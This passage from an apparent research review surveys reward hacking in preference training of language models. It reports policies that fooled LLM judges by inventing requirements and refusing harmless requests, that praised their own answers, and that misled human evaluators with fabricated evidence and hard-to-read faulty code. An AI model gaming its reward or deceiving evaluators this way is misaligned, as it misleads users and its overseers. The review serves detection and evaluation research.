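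The 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold scorer more closely than the 4B reasoning judge did, but policies trained with the 14B judge finished with low gold scores, while those trained with the 4B judge finished with high ones. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement of all, and its policies also received low gold scores. The distilled 4B reasoning judge and the 8B reasoning judge without distillation had almost identical agreement but led to opposite results.

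Exploitable errors can barely register in such a test, as a constructed example shows. Suppose the squared difference averages 1.2, against 10 expected by chance, so agreement is 88. If the judge's grade for one of the 738 answers in the test changes from a correct 0 to 9, the average rises by 81/738, or about 0.11, and agreement falls to about 87. A policy that learns to produce this kind of answer can do so for every prompt. If the test contains no such answer, agreement doesn't change.

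### What distillation passed on

Reasoning judges worked better when they were trained with distillation. Those trained by reinforcement learning alone saw only the gold scorer's grades, and policies hacked them in the same way as they hacked the non-reasoning judges. The judges distilled from low, medium and high reasoning effort wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before grading, and the longest reasoning led to the best final gold scores. An untrained Qwen3 4B that reasoned before grading soon gave its policies higher grades, but their gold scores improved only a little.

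Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising how a judge reasons can matter more than supervising its verdicts. Their results also fit a less favourable explanation, that distillation helped partly by making the judge's errors overlap more with the gold scorer's. A judge trained to copy the gold scorer's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit the judge can get high scores from the gold scorer too. A judge trained only on the grades develops errors of its own, and answers that exploit those errors get low scores from the gold scorer.

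The overlap cannot fully explain the strategy's success, because the strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the distillation. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may have similar weaknesses. Arena-Hard also offers Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its versions are easier to track. A test with a judge from another company would show whether the strategy also works outside OpenAI's models.

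The size of the judge also mattered. The 1.7B reasoning judges led to milder reward hacking than the non-reasoning judges of the same size, but the policies trained with them still got worse under the gold scorer.

### Pairwise judging

For the pairwise experiments, Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges to pick the better of two answers. The non-reasoning judge matched the gold scorer's choice 90.0% of the time, and the reasoning judge 94.8%. The reward for each of the Llama policy's answers was its win rate against the other answers in its group.

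The results followed the same pattern as with grades. Training on the non-reasoning judge led to severe reward hacking, while the policy trained on the reasoning judge scored well with the gold scorer by writing deceptive answers. Some of these answers made up requirements and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the made-up requirements as the user's own and to mark the other answer down for missing them. Comparison therefore also let the policy win by making the other answer look worse, without improving its own.

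Without the correction for style, this policy scored 99.2 in creative writing and 97.2 on hard prompts in Arena-Hard, the highest of any model listed. The correction put it slightly behind o3, by no more than two points on either part, but did not reveal the deception.

Training with the pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge on the same hardware. The pointwise runs took around 120 hours for 1,200 steps. A pairwise run of that length would take about a month, so Liu and colleagues did not attempt larger pairwise experiments.

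### A pairwise judge for creative writing

Other researchers report that pairwise judging does resist reward hacking. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge for creative writing, mostly in Chinese. The judge writes principles suited to the request, uses them to assess two answers, and scores each answer from 0 to 10. They compared the judge with a reward model as the signal for training a policy from the Qwen3 32B base model.

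The judge's training data came from the reward model's. The reward model learned from about 200,000 human preference pairs, and Jia and colleagues then used its scores to select around 10,000 clear-cut writing pairs for the judge. On two tests of writing preferences, the reward model picked the better answer 64.7% and 62.8% of the time, and the judge only 57.5% and 54.8%. The judge nevertheless produced the better policy:

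| Policy | Separate reward model | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B base | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Base model, trained on the reward model | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Base model, trained on the judge (Writing-Zero) | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| Fine-tuned model, trained on the reward model | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| Fine-tuned model, trained on the judge (Writing-R1) | 3.93 | 8.68 |

The first column of scores comes from a separate reward model, which the team trained on human preferences for its own test prompts and did not use to train the policies. The policy in the second row has the highest score in the table on WritingBench, a public benchmark, even though its writing had become largely unreadable. An automatic benchmark had again given a high score to useless answers, this time after training on an ordinary reward model.

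Jia and colleagues also measured how much of the policies' text explained how well their answers met the request. Answers from the policy trained on the reward model averaged 1,872 in length, including 417 of such explanation. Writing-Zero's answers averaged 1,292, including 58 of explanation. This is the sharpest contrast with the results of Liu and colleagues, whose pairwise judge led to a policy that repeatedly praised its own answers.

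However, the two policies differed in more than their scorers. The reward model worked with ordinary GRPO, while the judge worked with a method that compares each answer with one picked at random from its group. An answer earns 1 if it beats that reference and −1 if it doesn't, which limits the reward for exaggeration, as in Nanbeige4.1-3B's pairwise stage. The method also drops a prompt when the results are too one-sided. In a group of 16, it keeps a split of 12 wins to 4 losses and drops one of 13 to 3. This removes cases in which the reference happens to contain something that the judge greatly overrates. Either safeguard could have reduced reward hacking without any help from the judge. (The random reference may also have cost some accuracy, and *IRPM* points out that this loss remains unmeasured.)

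Human raters compared Writing-R1 with two other policies on 166 prompts. Writing-R1 won 47 times, lost 13 times and tied 106 times against the fine-tuned model it started from, which is good evidence that training on the judge made the answers better. It won 28 times, lost 18 times and tied 120 times against the policy trained on the reward model, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time if the two were equally good. The human comparison therefore supports the judge as a training signal but gives little evidence that it is better than the reward model. The raters also did not assess Writing-Zero, the policy for which the automatic scores showed the largest difference.

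### Rubrics written for each comparison

In the Open Rubric System, Jia and colleagues kept the random reference but replaced the trained judge with an unmodified Qwen3 model of 235 billion parameters. A general guideline tells the model how to write a rubric. For each pair of answers, the model first lists how they differ, then chooses weighted criteria that bear on those differences and gives a verdict from −2 to 2 on each one. A fixed formula outside the model combines them:

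score = Σ wₖ · vₖ / Σ wₖ

Suppose an answer is better on accuracy (weight 3, verdict 1), much better on tone (weight 2, verdict 2) and worse on brevity (weight 1, verdict −1). Its score is (3 + 4 − 1) / 6 = 1. The final reward adds points for meeting requirements that a program can check and subtracts points for missing them.

Liu and colleagues' experiment used rubrics based on the prompt alone. The Open Rubric System also scored worse with rubrics of this kind, and its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of scorers, fell from 90.7 to 86.2. But this measures accuracy on fixed pairs, which is a poor guide to behaviour in training.

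For the training comparison, Jia and colleagues kept the starting policy and the prompts the same and changed only the reward:

| Benchmark | Reward model | Pointwise rubrics | Pairwise rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

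This comparison is better controlled than the one in *Writing-Zero*, and pairwise rubrics score 2.9 points higher on average. More than two thirds of that gain comes from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing. Without it, the average gain is about one point. IFScale and IFEval both test whether a model follows instructions, and the added program checks may account for some of the improvement on them.

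The policy also changed in ways these benchmarks don't measure. Jia and colleagues describe its answers as more emotional and opinionated than those of the policy trained on the reward model, and suggest that a new ability may have emerged. The same change would appear if the judge scored emotional, opinionated answers higher and the policy learned to produce them. Having human readers compare the two policies' answers could help settle which explanation is right.

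### Whether the findings conflict

The three studies largely agree on the choice of scorer. In each, training with a judge that writes out an assessment led to higher scores from a separate evaluator than training with a scorer that gives its verdict directly. Liu and colleagues add that such scores can rise because the policy has learned to deceive. The other two studies contradict this only if they trained long enough for the problem to appear and had a way to detect it.

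The Open Rubric System run lasted 149 steps, whereas the steep rise in gold scores in Liu and colleagues' runs began after 700 steps or more. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the policies and training settings differed, and a policy with 235 billion parameters might start exploiting a judge's weaknesses sooner than one with 8 billion. Still, a run of 149 steps is weak evidence that the problem would not appear later. The run took 123 hours, with 128 graphics processors for the judge alone, so a run of 1,200 steps would have taken about six weeks at the same speed.

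The benchmarks in that run rule out the crudest form of deception, because a policy that refused every request would have scored very badly on IFEval and on the factual questions of Chinese SimpleQA. But neither benchmark would detect a policy that answered those questions properly and exploited the judge on open-ended requests.

A judge that scores well on benchmarks can still be fooled. With the Open Rubric System's instructions, gpt-oss-120b scored 93.3 on JudgeBench, a difficult test of judges, the highest score of any model Jia and colleagues tried. The same model was the gold scorer that accepted invented rules in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The rubric procedure might have protected it, because it requires the judge to examine the actual differences between two answers before choosing criteria, but Jia and colleagues leave systematic adversarial tests and defences against prompt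 injection to future work.

*Writing-Zero* has the strongest human evidence. Its raters would presumably have rejected a policy that refused to write, so Writing-R1 had not learned to refuse when they rated it. They rated one checkpoint, and with further training the policy could still have learned to exploit a weakness in its training signal.

### Adding a second scorer to a judge

Liu and colleagues trained every policy on one scorer at a time, so their experiments do not test combinations of scorers. They suggest ensembles of judges and prompts, and training judges on deceptive answers, as possible remedies. Two judges with different prompts would not be enough if both accepted the same invented rule, as the gold scorer did under several prompts.

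A different kind of scorer may offer more protection. A reward model trained on human choices might give a low score to a refusal of a harmless request, regardless of any claims it contains about itself. Taking the minimum of the two scores would then remove most of the reward for the strategy. Using a check for unnecessary refusals as a gate would block the strategy more directly, but a developer would have to know about it in advance.

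Another option is to show the judge a good answer to the same prompt, which would make an invented ban less plausible. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* describes policies that improve by judging their own answers with such references. A Llama 3 8B policy trained this way scored 73.1% on AlpacaEval and 58.7% on Arena-Hard, about as well as policies trained with fine-tuned reward models. Judges score both benchmarks, so these figures do not show whether reference answers prevent deception.

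Developers may also be able to examine a judge before training on it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) takes exploits published in earlier work and identifies which ones a policy trained on a given judge goes on to use. This could help a developer choose a second scorer that lacks the first one's most exploitable flaws. The method cannot cover strategies that nobody has described yet, as was the case with the invented rules until Liu and colleagues read the answers.

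Researchers could first test a mixture without new training by running several reward models and judges from different companies on the deceptive answers. Any scorer that gave these answers low scores would be a candidate for a combined reward, but only another long training run would show whether the policy could learn to mislead both scorers at once.

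## Evaluation outside the training loop: scorer tests, length and style controls, and human votes

Liu, Yu and colleagues found that their policy was deceptive by reading its answers, after a gold scorer and Arena-Hard's judge had both scored it highly. Other checks differ in how much they have in common with the training scorer. Testing the scorer on fixed answers involves no policy. A benchmark's judge is a separate model, but it may also favour long or confidently worded answers. Human voters have less in common with the scorer, although a reward model trained on human choices can reproduce their mistakes. A program that runs code or checks a final answer has the least in common with a learned scorer, but it can assess only some of the tasks people ask for.

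### Scorer accuracy and what people preferred

Static accuracy takes little effort to measure because it doesn't require training a policy. It helps a developer choose a training scorer only if it predicts how good the resulting policy will be. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes to test whether it does.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored them. Each reward model's top answer to a prompt became the chosen answer in a pair, and its answer at a randomly drawn rank, the same for all nine models, became the rejected one. DPO on the nine sets of pairs produced nine policies that differed only in the reward model used. For six days in September 2024, visitors to the voting site Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) compared these policies with each other and with three unaltered Llama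 models, without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

Frick, Li and colleagues, in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, their summary of the resulting benchmark, also give each reward model's static accuracy. The last two columns show how often it agreed with human votes on hard prompts, and how often it preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one:

| Reward model | Arena score of the policy (95% interval) | Agreement with votes | Correct answer preferred |
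|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 (1206–1226) | 66.6% | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 (1199–1219) | 64.6% | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 (1194–1212) | 62.1% | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 (1191–1209) | 59.1% | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 (1181–1198) | 60.6% | 61% |
| None (the starting model) | 1178 (1168–1187) | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 (1166–1185) | 62.4% | 61% |
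| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 56.6% | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 (1163–1182) | 61.0% | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 (1163–1180) | 59.3% | 61% |

Of the nine policies, four clearly beat the model they started from and a fifth was probably better. The other four ended slightly below the starting model, within the margin of error. The prompts, sampled answers and optimiser were held constant, so whether training helped depended on the choice of reward model. The reward model's size did not predict the result, since the one with 340 billion parameters produced the lowest-ranked policy.

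Frick and colleagues also found that, among these strong reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes for the trained policies. The best predictor of those votes was a reward model's agreement with individual human votes on other models' answers. Its accuracy at ranking whole models had almost no predictive value. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked 20 chat models almost exactly as people did on hard prompts, but agreed with them on only 56.6% of single comparisons. Agreement on single comparisons matters more because a policy trains on them.

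Their predictive measures reached a correlation of 0.77 with the votes, but with only nine policies, the 95% interval around such a correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They had also tried many combinations of measure and subject area. Much of the correlation depends on the two Athene models, which Frick and several co-authors had helped to build. The agreement figures in the table correlate with the Arena scores at 0.71 across all nine reward models and at 0.28 without those two.

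They found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker subject areas predicted human votes better than its average accuracy did. A plausible explanation is that an optimiser can exploit a weakness in one area even if the model is excellent elsewhere, and the average hides that weakness.

### Why a high rank may not carry over

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used a harder fixed test and also trained policies by reinforcement learning. The test has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six areas, the scorer must find the one correct answer among four, so guessing gives 25%. The sixth area has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Here the scorer should rank every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring "red" over "green", because a policy could optimise for such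 an arbitrary preference without giving better answers.

The benchmark predicted best-of-16 results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose from 16 answers per prompt, generated by one 8-billion-parameter model on seven tasks. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results.

Under PPO, the relationship between a reward model's benchmark score and the trained policy's performance largely disappeared. The starting policy, Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Malik and colleagues tried 17 reward models. Those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version, as long as they suited the starting policy. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher on the benchmark but often failed to improve the policy,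 even though Llama Instruct and Tülu descend from the same base model. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO also gave worse results. The gap persisted when Malik and colleagues weakened the KL penalty.

They therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. A developer would apply the recipe to a model from the policy's own family. This complicates the case for ensembles built from different base models, because some members may be weaker training signals for a given policy. One way around this is to train with a scorer from the policy's own family and keep an unrelated one for evaluation.

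The levelling-off is also weak evidence about over-optimisation, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs. Two reward models could produce policies that reach the same peak, even if one policy then holds steady and the other declines.

### What better preference data changed

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report a case in which crossing model families did no visible harm. They ran reinforcement learning on fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with several reward models. These are the average scores on two versions of Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and WildBench, another chat benchmark:

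| Reward model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork, Llama 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier Skywork, Gemma 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| Official instruction-tuned model | 40.2 | 51.2 |

The Llama-based V2 reward model produced the best Qwen policy, ahead of a smaller one from Qwen's own family. The earlier Llama-based model lowered the Llama policy's score, even though the two shared a family. A shared family is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result, at least on these benchmarks. All four benchmarks rely on a language-model judge, and the comparison doesn't report answer lengths, so it doesn't distinguish better answers from answers that merely score higher with these judges.

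The V2 reward models use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and their advantage comes from the training data. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million after checks by people, language models and reward models. In an earlier version of the data set, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set brought no improvement. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8B reward model to score higher than the best earlier 70B reward model, averaged over six scorer tests.

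Most of this improvement came from human checking. In one round of the process, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average test score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 3.2 points when annotators also had guidelines for the specific prompt, a search engine, and other models to help them check facts and run code.

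The new reward models were also much harder to mislead with style. On the RM-Bench pairs where presentation most favours the worse answer, the earlier Llama-based Skywork model chose correctly 49.3% of the time and its V2 successor 86.5%. In a separate test on private preference data, the V2 model agreed with people on 81.2% of pairs, against 74.3% for GPT-4o. These results are good reasons to try the V2 model as a training scorer, but both tests used fixed answers, not answers from a policy trained to raise its scores.

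### Removing length and style from a win rate

A benchmark judge tests the policy itself, but many judges favour long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would have been if the policy's answers had been as long as the baseline's. They fit this model to the judge's verdicts:

P(policy wins) = σ(a + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + d)

Here a is the policy's overall advantage over the baseline, Δ is the difference in length on one prompt, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and d adjusts for the prompt's difficulty. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out at large values, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. The length-controlled win rate is the average probability over all prompts when the middle term is set to zero.

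In a constructed example, a policy's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, φ is 1, a is −0.2 and d is 0. The length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, so the raw win rate is σ(0.56), about 64%. Without the length term, the win rate is σ(−0.2), or 45%, so the policy is slightly worse than the baseline at equal length.

The regression estimates φ from variation between prompts. If the policy wins more often on prompts where its answers are especially long, the regression attributes that difference to length. If every answer were longer by the same amount, it could not separate length from quality. A developer could game the estimate by cutting answers short on prompts where the policy does badly, so that the regression attributes the losses to brevity. Dubois and colleagues discourage this with a weak penalty on large values of φ.

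Length control greatly reduced the effect of asking a model to be brief or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% when asked for concise answers to 64.3% when asked for detail. After length control, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the gain could still be chance (p = 0.07).

Open models trained on preferences fell furthest in the corrected rankings, which suggests that length had inflated many of their earlier results. Length explains more of the gain in some cases than in others. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for detail raised its raw win rate by 14.3 points but its corrected rate by only 1.6. The same request raised Claude 2.1's raw rate by 8.7 points and its corrected rate by 5.0. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues switched to a general preference model, the raw result improved slightly but the length-corrected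 result got worse. The REINFORCE policy in *HelpSteer2-Preference* kept a large gain after the correction.

People favour long answers too. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, picks the longer answer. Its choices matched human votes on hard prompts 59.8% of the time, more often than those of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. When one of two answers was correct, it picked the correct one only 46% of the time, and only 31% of the time in programming, where the wrong answers were evidently often longer.

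LMArena therefore offers a similar correction for its human votes, which it calls style control. It adds differences in presentation to the Bradley-Terry model that turns votes into ratings:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + Σ βⱼ · Δⱼ)

The s terms are the models' strengths. The Δ terms are differences in length and in formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type, and each β is the weight voters give to one difference. If two models are equally strong and A's formatting adds 0.4 to the sum, A wins about 60% of the votes, but the style-controlled scores are correctly tied. When Frick and colleagues recalculated their results against style-controlled Arena scores, agreement with human votes became a slightly worse predictor of the trained policies' success, while accuracy on correct and incorrect answers predicted it as well as before. Agreement with human votes had therefore probably been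 predicting style in part.

Both corrections treat any effect of length as bias, so they can also remove credit for an explanation that a user needed. They don't adjust for features left out of the regression. The policy that exploited Arena-Hard's judge with an invented rule kept nearly all of its lead after style correction, because the rule was not a formatting feature.

### When approval rises without correctness

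In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people themselves can think a model has improved when it has only exploited its reward. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could measure human approval and correctness separately.

In the first task, Wen and colleagues used PPO to train Llama 2 7B to answer two-option questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. They trained it once with a reward model based on human assessments of arguments about such passages, and once with a reward model based on general votes in Chatbot Arena. In the second task, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote programs. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests supplied with its problem and 0 otherwise. This imitated reviewers in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. A program counted as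 truly correct only if it passed all the supplied tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers about passages and had three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

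| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a different mix of questions. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than random guessing between the two options.

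Although no one had instructed them to mislead anyone, the trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. Their faulty programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers usually look for.

These results come from small, older models and evaluators under time pressure, and the programming reward was unusually easy to satisfy. Experts with a few hours would presumably catch more errors, but three minutes is probably longer than many people spend on an everyday answer. The experiment also shows why human approval is not fully independent of a reward model trained on human choices. If people accept confident arguments without checking them, the reward model learns to score such arguments highly, and a policy that exploits it will also persuade people.

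### Votes in favour of preference-trained models

Human votes also provide some of the best evidence that preference training works. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained with Athene-RM-70B scored 38 points above its starting model, which on the usual Arena scale means winning about 55% of comparisons against it. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 50 points above the same starting model, so DPO on 8,000 prompts closed about three quarters of that gap.

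That gain is more convincing than a similar one on a judge-based benchmark, because voters asked their own questions, did not know which model wrote each answer and had no part in labelling the training pairs. Meta had already tuned the starting model to follow instructions, so it was also a strong baseline.

The votes don't show that the answers became more accurate, but Athene-RM-70B was also the best of the nine reward models at picking correct answers. A reward model's accuracy in mathematics predicted the votes better than its accuracy in any other subject with checkable answers. Approval did not track correctness in Wen and colleagues' experiments, but here a scorer's ability to recognise correct answers seems to have correlated with what people liked.

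Human raters in *Writing-Zero* likewise preferred the policy trained with the paper's judge to the fine-tuned model that training started from. Human votes suit creative writing particularly well, because its quality depends largely on readers' preferences. A vote after a quick reading is much weaker evidence of quality for a medical answer or a long program.

### The model that people voted on

A human vote applies only to the exact model that voters saw. In April 2025, Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised the LMArena score of an experimental chat version, which had reached second place. Meta had released different weights, and when LMArena tested the downloadable model, it ranked 32nd.

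LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that the first version was customised to appeal to human voters. The votes for it were genuine, but they didn't measure the quality of the released model. The gap between the two versions' rankings doesn't measure over-optimisation either, because the versions may have differed in several ways, and a low rank for one doesn't show that voters were wrong about the other.

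### Tests a small team can run

A held-out scorer is the simplest addition to a training run. The team picks a few hundred prompts, saves the policy's answers at regular intervals and has a second scorer compare them with the starting model's answers. If the training score keeps rising while the policy's win rate under the second scorer falls, the run has probably gone too far. The second scorer should come from a different base model and different preference data. The team needs to check this, because two popular reward models may be closely related. Of the 20 reward models with the highest RewardBench scores that Liu and colleagues examined, 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data.

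Tasks with checkable answers can reveal problems that a second learned scorer could miss. Instruction tests such as IFEval, mathematics problems and programming tasks can run automatically at every checkpoint. The tests should be harder than anything used in the reward, since the programs in Wen and colleagues' study passed two easy tests but failed the rest. Small changes in score mean little, because two equally good models that solve 70% of problems can easily differ by five points on a set of 500. A team should therefore look for a steady decline over several checkpoints.

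For a blind human comparison, the team can sample several answers per prompt from the old and new policies and pair answers of similar length. Raters see each pair in random order, without labels. Prompts without such a pair need to be counted separately, because they may be the ones where the new policy has started to pad its answers. In 200 comparisons that aren't ties, the new policy needs about 115 wins to make chance an unlikely explanation. Detecting an advantage as small as that of Frick and colleagues' best policy would take roughly 700 such comparisons.

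Raters also need time and the means to check facts, as the annotation experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests. If the team includes some questions with known answers, it can calculate how often raters accept a wrong answer from each policy. If that rate rises along with overall approval, the policy has become more persuasive, and the extra approval is not evidence of better answers.

Reading samples takes an afternoon and can reveal tricks no one thought to measure. If a trick appears in 3% of answers, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. The sample should come from late checkpoints, because the policies trained by Liu, Yu and colleagues seem to have developed their strategy only after several hundred steps. Reading the highest-scoring answers next to earlier answers to the same prompts also helps. For example, a refusal that cites an official-sounding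 policy may look reasonable on its own but very different beside the helpful answer that the same model gave 500 steps earlier.
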